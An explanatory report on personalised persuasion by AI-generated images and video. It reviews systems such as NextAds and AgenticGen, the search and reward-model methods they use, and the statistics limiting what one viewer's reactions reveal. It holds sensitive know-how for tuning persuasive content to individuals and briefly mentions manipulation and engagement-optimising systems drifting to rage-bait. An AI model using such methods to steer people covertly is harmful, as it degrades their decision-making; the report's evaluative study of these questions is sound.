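# Personalised persuasion by AI through images and video, and whether it works

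## What is personalised persuasion through images and video?

Personalised persuasion means choosing or making a message to fit one person, to change what that person believes or does. A good salesperson does this in conversation. Doing it with images or video used to be impractical because a photograph or film cost too much to make for one person. AI programs that generate images and video from a written description have removed most of that cost. Software can also record how a viewer reacts to one picture and use that reaction to make the next.

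Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, describe how this could work in advertising. In their example, a viewer scrolling through short videos quickly swipes away an advert that a video generator made to suit that viewer's browsing history. The system records the swipe, takes it as a sign that the opening was weak, and makes the next advert faster and more informative. A series of adverts can also tell a story. For an espresso machine, the viewer would first see the weekday rush and the wait for coffee, then a quiet cup at home, then a weekend brunch, and finally the product details and a push to buy.

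The swipe in this example is hypothetical. Xu and colleagues tested standalone adverts on the stored browsing histories of 50 people, with no live audience, and had another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the results. The personalised adverts averaged 7.1 out of 10 for matching a person's preferred style, and the generic ones averaged 1.8. That score reflects how closely an advert resembles things the person has already looked at, not whether they would buy anything. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny says a social media feed shaped wholly to one person is "not here yet".

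### From a message for everyone to a message for one

Some definitions of persuasion are broader than others. Burtell and Woodside, quoted in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), define AI persuasion as altering users' beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) also includes shaping or reinforcing people's behaviour and preferences. The broader definition suits images better, because a photograph can move someone to donate without changing their opinions.

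Personalised persuasion also includes manipulation, meaning influence that exploits biases or misrepresents facts in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that in rational persuasion, the evidence must hold up when the person examines it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice. Pictures probably make this harder, because a photograph of a diseased lung both provides evidence and frightens the viewer.

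A health ministry that wants fewer people to smoke can put the same poster in every bus shelter. It can also use targeting, which means choosing content for a group that shares a trait such as age, party or personality type. For example, it might show young women one film and retired men another. Or it can use individual tuning, which means adjusting content based on one person's own data or reactions, such as making a film for one smoker based on what that smoker has watched, skipped and said. The data may come from a questionnaire that the person fills in once. In a closed loop, they come from the viewing itself, and each measured response determines what the person sees next.

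Health researchers call fitting a message to an individual "tailoring". Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman (1999), in *One size does not fit all*, argued for its use in printed leaflets. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* treats tailoring, targeting, customising and personalising as names for the same thing. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz describe a personalised message as one fitted to someone's unique preferences, needs and motivations. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* requires only that the message match the recipient's psychological profile. In that paper's four studies, with 1,788 participants, personalised messages that ChatGPT wrote had more influence than non-personalised ones.

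The difference matters because, according to Kellogg Insight, most research has matched messages to a single personality trait. A message written for extraverts can be used for every extravert, so much of the evidence for what is called personalised persuasion is about targeting.

A message can suit someone without being made for them. *Tailored and targeted health communication* (2003) reports that untailored messages which happened to suit a reader had effects similar to tailored ones. If the effect comes from how well the message suits the person, choosing well from a large enough library of ready-made clips might work as well as generating new ones. A generator would then be useful when the library has nothing suitable.

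### Generators and objectives

An image generator is a program trained on a very large number of pictures with descriptions. One common type, the diffusion model, starts from random visual noise and removes it in steps, bringing the picture closer to the user's description each time. Video generators do something similar for a sequence of frames, which must be consistent so that a face still looks like the same person's as it turns. The user guides the result with words, or supplies an existing picture and sets how much the program should change it.

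None of these controls specifies the effect on a viewer. A request for a sad dog produces a picture of a sad dog, which may not make anyone who sees it sad. To search for pictures that affect people in a particular way, a system also needs an objective, which is a measured quantity that it tries to raise, such as clicks, viewing time, a rating or a brain signal. It can then try variants, keep those that score well and vary them again.

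Adapting images to feedback from a viewer does not by itself count as personalised persuasion. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes an art project in which a viewer wears an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software measures how complex the signal has been over the past two seconds. It uses the result to choose between two written prompts and to set how strongly a diffusion model redraws the frames of an old film, such as the 1931 *Frankenstein*. This is a closed loop, because the film changes with the viewer's brain activity. But the system has no objective and does not compare the effects of different pictures, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues did not evaluate how the film affected its viewers.

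A system with an objective optimises the metric it is given rather than the purpose behind it. A platform that rewards engagement may end up encouraging "rage-bait", as *Sociotechnical Implications* warns, even if nobody there meant to make people angry.

### What the experiments measure

Studies of images and video stop at very different points between the eye and a changed life.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What a good result leaves open |
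|---|---|---|
| What the viewer sees | Which of two pictures looks more like a cat | Whether the viewer cares |
| Brain response | EEG or brain-scanner signal during viewing | What the viewer feels or thinks |
| Momentary feeling | A rating straight after the picture | Whether the viewer keeps watching |
| Attention or click | Viewing time, swipes, clicks | Whether the viewer agrees |
| Stated belief | Survey answers before and after | Whether the viewer acts |
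| Behaviour | A purchase, donation, signature or vote | Whether the viewer would do it again |
| Lasting change | The same measures weeks or months later | How much longer the change will hold |

"Stated belief" is shorthand for beliefs and attitudes, and surveys cover both. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) defines a belief as a judgement of probability and an attitude as an evaluation. For example, "smoking causes cancer" expresses a belief, and "smoking is disgusting" expresses an attitude.

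Some measures fall between the table's rows. For *PVP*, a collection of 28,454 persuasive images, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each image motivated them to adopt a behaviour such as not smoking. The ratings are people's immediate estimates of their own motivation. Kim and colleagues did not follow up on what people did, which would have been a very large task for 596 different messages. Other work stays near the top of the table. In a real-time test in *MindPilot* (2026), ten people memorised a picture, then rated how similar it was to each of a series of others, which the system adapted to their EEG. The result is evidence about brain responses and perceived similarity, not belief.

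Success in one row may not carry over to the next. For example, a sudden flash draws the eye but gives no reason to believe anything, and a click can come from curiosity or disgust. The order is also only rough, because people can skip a row. Someone who already supports a cause may need only a nudge, not a change of mind, to sign a petition for it.

### Reading the numbers

The best evidence on the gap between belief and behaviour comes from studies of text. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Some participants chatted with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, and others with one that kept to a neutral topic. Participants were randomly assigned to these conversations, so the groups differed on average only in which one they had. Any later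 difference between the groups was therefore due to the conversation or to chance, rather than to the persuaded group containing more people who like petitions.

In the second experiment, the persuasive chat raised the petition signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. A percentage point is a difference between two percentages, not a percentage change. If 10 people in 100 sign without the chat and 30 in 100 sign with it, the rate has risen by 20 percentage points, which is a 200 per cent increase.

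Opinion scales have no such natural unit, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. When the scores form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments whose treatments had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour rose by only 0.36. On a bell curve, the average treated person would score higher than about 75 in 100 untreated people on intention, but higher than only about 64 in 100 on behaviour.

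Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they always rise together). *Inconsistency between words and deeds* pooled 109 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. People with stronger intentions tend to exercise more, but there are many exceptions. A correlation alone cannot show that strengthening people's intentions would make them exercise more; showing that requires random assignment.

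Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most also got the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few points; with eight, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. More tellingly, the strategy of supplying facts about the issue shifted attitudes most but increased signing least, by 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already did.

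Older research suggests otherwise. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The two findings can be reconciled. A survey may be a fair guide to which of two ordinary messages is better but a poor guide to how many people will act, and it may fail at both when one message informs and the other urges people to act. It is safest to measure both attitudes and behaviour, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did. It compared an AI model with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, once on changing attitudes and again on raising real donations, and the AI did better both times. None of these studies shows how well a click or a brain signal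 predicts a belief.

### Three questions about feasibility

Whether a system like the one in *NextAds* could steer a particular person depends on three things, and the answers need not agree.

A stimulus is any image, video or other item shown to a person to produce a response. A fair test of whether a search can find better stimuli compares its results with good material made without it, using fresh measurements. If the experimenter reuses the scores that guided the search, a clip that scored well by chance will look like a strong one. The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein have warned about how far such a search could go.

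If the viewer who swiped early gets a faster advert and watches it to the end, the advert may have worked because it suited that viewer or because it is better for nearly everyone. In the second case, the search has worked but the personal fit has added nothing. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can give some people the item that suits them and others, at random, an equally good item that may not. One experiment that Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tailored health communication in a digital world* came close to this. Participants received instructions for breast self-examination as text, illustrated text or video, either in the form they preferred or in one picked at random. Those who got their preferred form had a stronger intention to do the examination, but they remembered no more of the instructions. Across health research generally, Smit and colleagues call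 the effects of tailoring content real but small.

The effect may not last. A belief may fade once the person stops viewing, and the system may also become less persuasive during viewing as the person tires of its methods, which Xu and colleagues call "creative fatigue" and list among the problems to solve. Research on language models provides little evidence on this, because most of the experiments reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) were one-off encounters, such as rating a single fixed message, and only one explicitly used personalisation. Health research has followed people for longer. Smit and colleagues report a trial in six hospitals where chronically ill patients received tailored text messages along with consultations that nurses had fitted to their needs. A gain in the patients' self-efficacy, roughly their confidence that they could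 keep to the treatment, was still present after six months.

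## How would a system search for images and videos that work on one person?

Xu and colleagues write the search for an effective advert as a maximisation problem. Given a user u, a product p and a context c, such as the clip that the person is already watching, the system should find the video

v* = arg max U(v | u, p, c), over all v in V.

V is the set of all possible videos. U, the utility, is a number that measures how well a video works on that person, for that product, in that context. "Arg max" means the video with the highest U. The same formula covers other kinds of persuasion if a cause or a candidate replaces the product.

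Because the values of U aren't known in advance, a system has to show a video and measure the reaction, or estimate what the reaction would be. It usually measures a stand-in, such as viewing time, and each showing uses up some of the viewer's patience. The methods below differ mainly in how they work with few and unreliable measurements.

### Choosing from a stock or generating something new

Xu and colleagues say that most personalised video advertising still works by retrieval. Professionals make a set of videos, and the system picks the one with the highest estimated utility for each viewer. The set may contain nothing that suits a particular person, and viewers' reactions can improve only the next batch of videos.

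A system that generates videos can choose from all of V, not just the stock. The best video in V is at least as good as the best one in the stock, because the stock is part of V. But V is too large for a system to try every video, as it could with a stock of 12, so it may search for a long time and still end up with something worse than a good professional clip.

Generation is also slow. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a test on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where writing a new advert title for each search request took too long. The developers instead sorted users into 256 groups and had a language model write titles for each group in advance, and the system chose among these when a request came in. Three advertising measures rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. This counts as targeting in this report, and it involved only text. For video, Xu and colleagues suggest preparing likely adverts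 in advance, or playing a ready-made opening while the system generates the rest.

### Three rounds with one viewer

Suppose the owner of a swimming pool wants Ana, an adult who cannot swim, to take evening lessons. A system shows her 30-second adverts and is set up to maximise how many seconds she watches. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Round | Clip | Seconds watched |
|---|---|---|
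| 1 | Fast lane swimmer | 3, then 5 |
| 1 | Children splashing | 9, then 3 |
| 1 | Nervous adult beginner with a coach | 8, then 14 |
| 2 | Beginner, with a faster opening | 10 |
| 2 | Beginner, with music | 9 |
| 2 | Beginner aged about 60 | 16 |
| 3 | Beginner aged about 60, shown again | 12 |
| 3 | Beginner aged about 60, with a friend | 18 |

In round 1 the system has three ready-made clips. Choosing among fixed options with unknown payoffs is called a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. After one showing each, the clip of splashing children leads with 9 seconds, and a program that stopped there would have chosen it. A bandit method keeps showing the other clips too, but shows a clip less often as the evidence against it grows. After the second showings, the beginner clip leads with an average of 11 seconds. The method needs only a set of clips and a measurable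 reaction, but it can never find anything better than the best clip in the set.

Round 2 uses evolutionary search. The system generates several variants of the best clip so far, shows them and keeps the winner. This requires a generator that can make controlled changes, but no theory of why a clip works. The drawback is that every failed variant uses up a showing.

By round 3 the system has nine measurements, and it fits a surrogate model to them. The model uses features of a clip, such as the beginner's age or the pace of the editing, to predict how long Ana will watch, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The system can then score hundreds of possible clips without showing her any of them. Suppose two stand out. A slower version of the round 2 winner has a predicted viewing time of 17 seconds, give or take 1, and a version in which the beginner learns beside a friend has one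 of 15 seconds, give or take 6. The second prediction is less certain because no clip so far has included a friend.

One common rule for choosing between them is expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)],

where f(x) is the unknown viewing time for clip x, f* is the best time so far and E is the average over the model's uncertainty. With f* at 16 seconds and uncertainty in the shape of a bell curve, the slower clip has an expected improvement of about 1.1 seconds and the clip with the friend about 1.9. The system therefore shows the clip with the lower prediction, because it has a better chance of being much better than anything so far.

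Ana watches it for 18 seconds. When she sees the round 2 winner again, she watches for only 12 seconds, down from 16, so some of the 18 seconds may also be luck. Her viewing time also doesn't show whether she will book a lesson.

### A real search with a person in the loop

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a search like round 3 with real choices. Each person had a target picture that the image generator had no access to. In each of 50 rounds, the person saw four new images and picked the one closest to the target. The surrogate model assigned every image a hidden satisfaction score f, and the probability of picking image w was modelled as exp(f_w) divided by the sum of exp(f) over all four. Images with higher scores were more likely to be picked but not certain to be, which allowed for careless or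 inconsistent choices. To keep the search small, the system adjusted a limited set of warping controls inside the generator rather than individual pixels.

Thirty other volunteers then compared the results of several methods with the target. The search guided by a person had a win rate of 71 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the same search guided by an automatic measure of image similarity, even though that measure had direct access to the target. Showing ten images a round worked less well than showing four, probably because people choose less reliably from a large set. The search also stalled when all the options looked equally good or equally bad.

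Matching a target is much easier than persuading someone. In a matching task, the person wants the search to succeed and compares every image with the same picture. Someone scrolling past adverts has no reason to help, and may react differently to the tenth advert than to the first. A search can also use feedback other than choices, such as the EEG signals in the MindPilot test.

A surrogate model can reuse what it has learned from other people when it adapts to a new person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports a method that trains one image evaluator on data from many people and then fits a separate set of weights for each user. Tested on past choices by 631 real users, the personal weights were 5.5 to 7.9 per cent more accurate than shared weights at predicting which of two images someone had preferred.

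### Training the generator against a learned reward

The searches described so far look for a good input and leave the generator unchanged. A developer can also train the generator, or the program that plans its outputs, so that good results come out more often. This requires a learned reward (a surrogate model that scores each output during training) and far more data than one person could supply.

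The largest test of this with real viewers is *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026), from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. An AI model looks at a product's existing pictures and clips, chooses editing strategies and writes a detailed plan, which video generators and editing software carry out. To find out which plans worked, Bu and colleagues attached 12 generated videos to each product and showed them to TikTok users at random. The normal advertising system would have distorted click rates by giving some videos more and better exposure than others. They counted only videos that had been shown at least 1,000 times.

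Bu and colleagues paired the videos with the highest and lowest click rates in each group of 12. From about a million such pairs, the reward model learned to give each video a score r. It set the probability that video A had a higher click rate than video B to σ(r_A − r_B), where σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. On pairs held back from training, the model picked the video with the higher click rate 60.85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers then trained the planning model, first on pairs of better and worse plans and then on its own new attempts, which the reward model scored.

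In a live comparison on TikTok, the trained system raised the click rate by 2.72 per cent over an earlier version of AgenticGen that had not learned from clicks. It also raised the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other desired action by 2.63 per cent. These are relative changes, so 1,000 clicks would become about 1,027. The earlier version had raised the click rate by 3.48 per cent over TikTok's previous, largely hand-configured system, so automating the work raised the click rate more than learning from viewers did.

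None of this tailored a video to an individual viewer. AgenticGen takes the product and its materials as input, but nothing about the user, so in the notation above it searches for a video with a high U(v | p). Bu and colleagues say the reward model was only moderately accurate partly because they lacked data on viewers' behaviour.

They also trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality, to catch visual faults and clickbait. It agreed with the human judges on 69.5 per cent of pairs but picked the video with more clicks on only 53.3 per cent, so optimising for quality is evidently different from optimising for clicks.

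### Rewriting the prompt for one person's taste

Retraining a generator for every viewer would take a lot of computation. Changing only the prompt, the written description that the generator works from, takes less. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of AI-generated images from some 200 people and trained a model to predict how much a given person would like a given image. A language model then wrote 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator drew each one, and the predictor scored the images for that person. The best prompt became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. This is evolutionary search again, with the predictor serving as a surrogate model whose scores replace the person's own ratings during the search.

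In the final stage, six real users from the original group made 7,650 comparisons between pairs of images, without knowing how either image had been made. Maerten and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Images optimised for the person judging them scored 1065, images optimised for one of the other five scored 1038, and images from the original prompts scored 1016.

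On the usual Elo scale, the 49-point gap between the first and last of these means that people would prefer the image made for them to the original about 57 per cent of the time. Images made for somebody else also gained 22 points over the original, so that part of the gap reflects a general improvement. The remaining 27 points are the gain from personal fit, equivalent to being preferred about 54 per cent of the time. This is a small effect on momentary liking, measured in six people who had already rated many images, but it is one of the few results that isolate personal fit, because the comparison includes images made for other people.

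### The NextAds workflow

NextAds combines several of these methods in a closed loop. A planning component reads the stored information about the viewer, picks an angle that links the viewer's interests to the product, and writes a storyboard. A generating component turns the storyboard into video. A checking component scores the video for quality and fit, and looks for problems such as false claims, use of sensitive personal information or a celebrity's unlicensed face. If something is wrong, a revising component identifies whether the plan or its execution caused it and requests the smallest change that would fix it.

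The system's memory holds a profile of the viewer, the current viewing situation, and a record of earlier adverts and the reactions to them. After an advert has run, the revising component would use viewing time and purchases, like failed checks, as evidence about which choice to change. It could adjust the opening, pace or tone of the next advert, or move on to the next part of a story, as in the espresso-machine series. Continuing a story means the system has to search for a good sequence, and a dull first advert may be worthwhile if it makes the third one work.

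Xu and colleagues built and ran the steps that come before release. GPT-4o did the planning and OpenAI's Sora 2 made the videos. In one demonstration, the checker found a rival drink in a Coca-Cola advert built around milk tea, and the system switched to a crochet theme. In place of real viewers, the demonstrations used browsing histories from two public datasets and a few users simulated by a language model. Xu and colleagues have only proposed the part of the loop that learns from reactions after release, with worked illustrations.

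Their tests did find problems that a live system would also face. One set placed adverts inside a video the user had already chosen to watch. Personalisation raised the AI judge's score for matching the user's interests from 2.2 to 8.3 out of 10. But scores fell from 9.6 to 2.8 for variety among one user's adverts, and from 9.6 to 7.9 for showing the product correctly. Low variety is bad for the viewer, and it also hinders a search because the system learns little more from ten similar adverts than from one. Personalisation could also damage the advert itself. For example, an Adidas advert for someone interested in Nike might pick up shapes like Nike's swoosh.

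### Personalised thumbnails with real viewers

In *What Would You Click?*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) showed people video thumbnails personalised for them. Thumbnails are the still images that people click to start a video. Thirty participants aged 18 to 35 each browsed the same 100 videos, chose at least 20 that interested them, then watched and rated those. From these ratings, the system estimated which moments of a new video would appeal to each person. It then edited the best frame, more or less heavily depending on whether the person's earlier choices looked realistic or stylised. Each thumbnail took about three and a half minutes to make, which is too long for a live feed.

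Each participant then saw sets of thumbnails for 20 recommended videos and clicked the most appealing one in each set. They chose one of the personalised thumbnails 63.3 per cent of the time, a thumbnail from the best competing method 8.3 per cent of the time, and the video's original thumbnail 7.6 per cent of the time.

The gap between 63.3 and 8.3 per cent greatly overstates the method's advantage, because Zhao and colleagues showed their own thumbnails at several editing strengths, while each of the six competitors had one entry. They report results for five strengths. If all five appeared each time, someone clicking at random would have picked their method 45 per cent of the time. Divided among five versions, 63.3 per cent averages 12.7 per cent each. That is still higher than 8.3 per cent, and they report that every strength beat every competitor.

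Even that advantage may not come from personal fit. No participant saw a thumbnail made for somebody else, a comparison that Maerten and colleagues included. The edited thumbnails also scored highest on automatic measures of image quality, so they may have been better pictures for everyone. The system learned each person's preferences only once and did not use the later clicks to make anything new, so the experiment was not a closed loop.

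### Why not use simulated viewers?

A search that needs hundreds of reactions would exhaust any real viewer. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a survey of work on tuning image generators to people, accepts computed estimates of human preference as objectives, as well as people's direct ratings and choices. Xu and colleagues suggest building realistic simulated users, so that a system could improve an advert many times before anyone saw it. A simulated user is usually a language model that can process images or video and is given a description of the person to imitate. Some research already relies on simulated users. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) presents a way to ask a user only the most informative questions, and tests it on artificial preferences and on GPT-4.1-mini in place of a person.

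Simulated viewers are fairly good at finding obvious faults. In *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*, Savytski, Lei and colleagues (2026) built them from real YouTube comments and film reviews, and had 50 of them criticise short AI-generated videos over five rounds. The simulated viewers pointed out, for example, that a man was using his phone's torch to read a map in a brightly lit station. Acting on such comments often removed one fault and added another. The researchers also screened a ten-minute film, and 20 audience members rated the refined version 4.1 out of 5, against 2.4 for the unrefined one. But the students who wrote the film chose which comments to follow, so the ratings do not show what simulated feedback could do alone. The simulated viewers also represented types of audience rather than particular people.

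Imitating a particular person seems to be much harder. *ReactionBench* (2026) tested how well AI models understand viewers' reactions to videos. On one task, GPT-5 scored 1.96 out of 5 without the viewer's reaction, 2.69 with it, and 2.75 with a different viewer's reaction instead. Having a reaction helped, but there was no sign that it mattered whose it was. A simulator with this weakness would steer every search towards much the same video, whoever the viewer was. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, though, and newer ones may do better.

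The distribution of the simulated ratings is also a problem. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) had two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni, predict how engaging real people would find short videos. The predictions were too low on average and bunched in the middle of the scale. The low average does little harm, since it need not change which video ranks first. Bunching matters more, because the goal of the search is to find the rare clip that one person finds exceptional, and bunched ratings make that clip hard to tell from an ordinary one.

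Studies of people using software reached similar conclusions, though they did not involve persuasion or video. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that simulated users tend to click where the designer intended and fail to reproduce mistakes that many real people make. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated an AI assistant's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the results.

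Search makes such errors worse because it favours any video that the simulator overrates. Maerten and colleagues found this with two widely used models of general image preference. Optimising prompts for either model produced oversaturated pictures with a generic "AI look". The models scored these pictures highly, but real viewers ranked them below the images from the original prompts. The optimised pictures had Elo scores of 959 and 922, compared with 1016 for the originals.

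## How much can a system learn from one person's reactions?

If simulated viewers are a poor guide to a particular person, a system has to learn from that person's own reactions. Each reaction is only a rough measurement, because someone may swipe away a good advert when their bus arrives or let a dull one play to the end while cooking. Averaging many reactions reduces the effect of such accidents, but one person provides a limited number of them to average.

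### Telling two versions apart

Suppose a viewer would click on one version of an advert 5 per cent of the time and on another 6 per cent of the time. A conventional test of which is better has to meet two requirements. If the versions are equally good, it should report a difference no more than 5 per cent of the time (the significance level). If the difference is real, it should detect it at least 80 per cent of the time (the power). Each version then needs about

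n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

showings, where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the two requirements. For 5 and 6 per cent, n is about 8,150, or 16,300 showings in all. A person who saw ten of the system's adverts a day would need about four and a half years to get through them.

A rating gives more information than a click, which is only a yes or a no and nearly always a no. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between the average ratings of two versions, a test needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ratings of each. For d = 0.3, that is about 175 of each, or 350 in all. The people who rated images for Maerten and colleagues rated 365 each on average, which would have been just enough to detect one difference of this size.

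Large differences are much easier to detect, because doubling the difference cuts the number of reactions needed to about a quarter. Telling a 5 per cent click rate from a 10 per cent one takes about 430 showings of each version, while detecting a rating difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 ratings of each. So a system could soon learn that someone hates horror films, but might never learn which of two endings that person prefers.

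A search can also work with less certainty than a conventional test, because it only has to pick the better version more often than the worse one. If two versions differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the better one will have the higher average rating about 83 per cent of the time after 20 ratings of each. If their click rates are 5 and 6 per cent, similar reliability takes about 1,000 showings of each.

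### Choosing the best of many candidates

A surrogate model can screen candidates without using up any of the viewer's reactions. Suppose it scores N candidates and the system shows only the one with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between the model's predictions and the person's actual reactions. A candidate predicted to be x standard deviations better than average will turn out, on average, to be only r × x better, because part of its high score is error. The expected gain over a randomly chosen candidate is therefore about

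r × E[largest of N draws from a standard bell curve].

| Candidates scored | Expected largest draw | Gain if r = 0.25 | Gain if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.96 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 2.43 |

The gains are in standard deviations of the person's reactions. Kim and colleagues' best model predicted how persuasive people would find an image with an r of 0.25. At that accuracy, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the gain by about half. Doubling the accuracy without adding candidates would raise it more.

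The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one bell curve, and that the model is as accurate for extreme candidates as for ordinary ones. A generator that produces 10,000 near-copies of one picture breaks the first assumption. The second is doubtful because, as with simulated viewers, a search favours candidates that the model overrates.

The value of r may also overstate how well a model could choose pictures for one person. Kim and colleagues calculated it across many people and messages, and some messages did better than others whatever the picture. Images urging drivers to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19 out of 10, while images urging people to do squats averaged 1.70. A model can score well on such data by learning that road safety messages do better than squat messages, which would not help it choose among 100 pictures of squats for one reluctant person.

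Maerten and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each person, though they measured liking, not persuasion. For people whose ratings were not used in training, their personalised model reached a correlation of 0.47, while the best general model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, reached 0.44. With 100 candidate images, the formula gives a gain of 1.18 standard deviations for the personalised model and 1.11 for the general one. Nearly all the benefit would therefore come from choosing images that people in general like, and the small remainder may partly reflect the personalised model's more suitable training data.

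### How much taste is private?

How well a general model can do depends on how much people agree. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) measured this by asking people to rate the attractiveness of photographed faces twice, a week apart. Shared taste is when nearly everyone rates a face highly, and private taste is when one person rates it well above the general opinion both times. A difference between the same person's two ratings counts as error. Without the second session, the study could not have separated private taste from error.

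Across three experiments, private taste accounted for 44 to 56 per cent of the variation due to private and shared taste combined. Error accounted for 18 to 22 per cent of the total variation. These figures exclude some people's tendency to rate everything highly, which doesn't help a system decide what to show them.

Hönekopp pointed out that a large group's average ratings of faces can be stable even when individuals hardly agree. If 80 judges' ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10, their average still has a reliability of 0.90. Earlier researchers had concluded from such stable averages that people mostly agree about faces. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* found the same contrast with everyday photographs. The average beauty ratings of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.98, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.40 on average.

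Private taste matters more for abstract images than for faces or scenes. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used Hönekopp's method and found that private taste accounted for about 75 per cent of taste in abstract art and 40 per cent in faces. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings by 1,547 Australian twins. Stable differences between individuals explained 69 per cent of the variation for abstract images, 44 per cent for faces and 35 per cent for scenes. The twin analysis excluded people whose repeated ratings were inconsistent, which probably makes taste look steadier than it is.

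*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found the most agreement between people about faces and landscapes, and much less about architecture and art. People were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of image, so carelessness alone does not explain the lower agreement about buildings. The pattern also held for the effort people made to keep a picture on the screen by pressing keys rapidly, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

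Similar evidence exists for film. Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026), in *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, had people move a slider to show how beautiful a film shown without sound looked from moment to moment. A model could predict one viewer's ratings from features such as colour and symmetry after being trained on the average of the other viewers' ratings. Its predictions were better for the nature documentary *Home* than for *Loving Vincent*, which is animated in the style of van Gogh's paintings.

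These shares limit how much individual tuning can add. If half of the stable variation in taste is private, perfect predictions of shared taste alone would correlate with a person's stable liking at √0.5, or about 0.71. Using those predictions to choose from 100 candidates would gain 1.77 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for perfect predictions of the person's own stable liking, so individual tuning could add at most 0.73. If three-quarters of taste is private, as for abstract art, it could add up to 1.25. The models of Maerten and colleagues are far below both limits.

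The ceiling also depends on which candidates the system is choosing between. When Hönekopp looked only at faces of middling average attractiveness, the private share of taste rose to 84 per cent, compared with 35 per cent among the most and least attractive faces. Private taste was about equally strong in both sets, but the middling faces differed much less in general appeal. Similarly, once a system has discarded the adverts that nobody likes, the rest should differ less in general appeal, and knowing the individual should become more useful.

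All this concerns beauty and liking, and responses to persuasion may divide differently.

### Borrowing from other people

When one person has given few reactions, a system can fill the gap with data from others. A standard statistical method estimates a person's response as

w × (the person's own average) + (1 − w) × (the group's average), with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

Here n is the number of reactions from the person, σ² is the variance of the noise in each reaction, and τ² is the variance of true responses between people. Suppose click rates for a type of advert average 5 per cent, and people's true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then σ²/τ² is about 119, so a person has to see about 119 such adverts before their own record counts as much as the group average in the best estimate of their click rate.

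*Personalize at Test Time* applies the same idea to pictures. Its developers started with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles and moods. Fitting a separate weight for each attribute to a few dozen choices would mostly fit noise, so they compressed the attributes into 50 shared dimensions. User u's weights on these dimensions are

λ_u = G + b_u,

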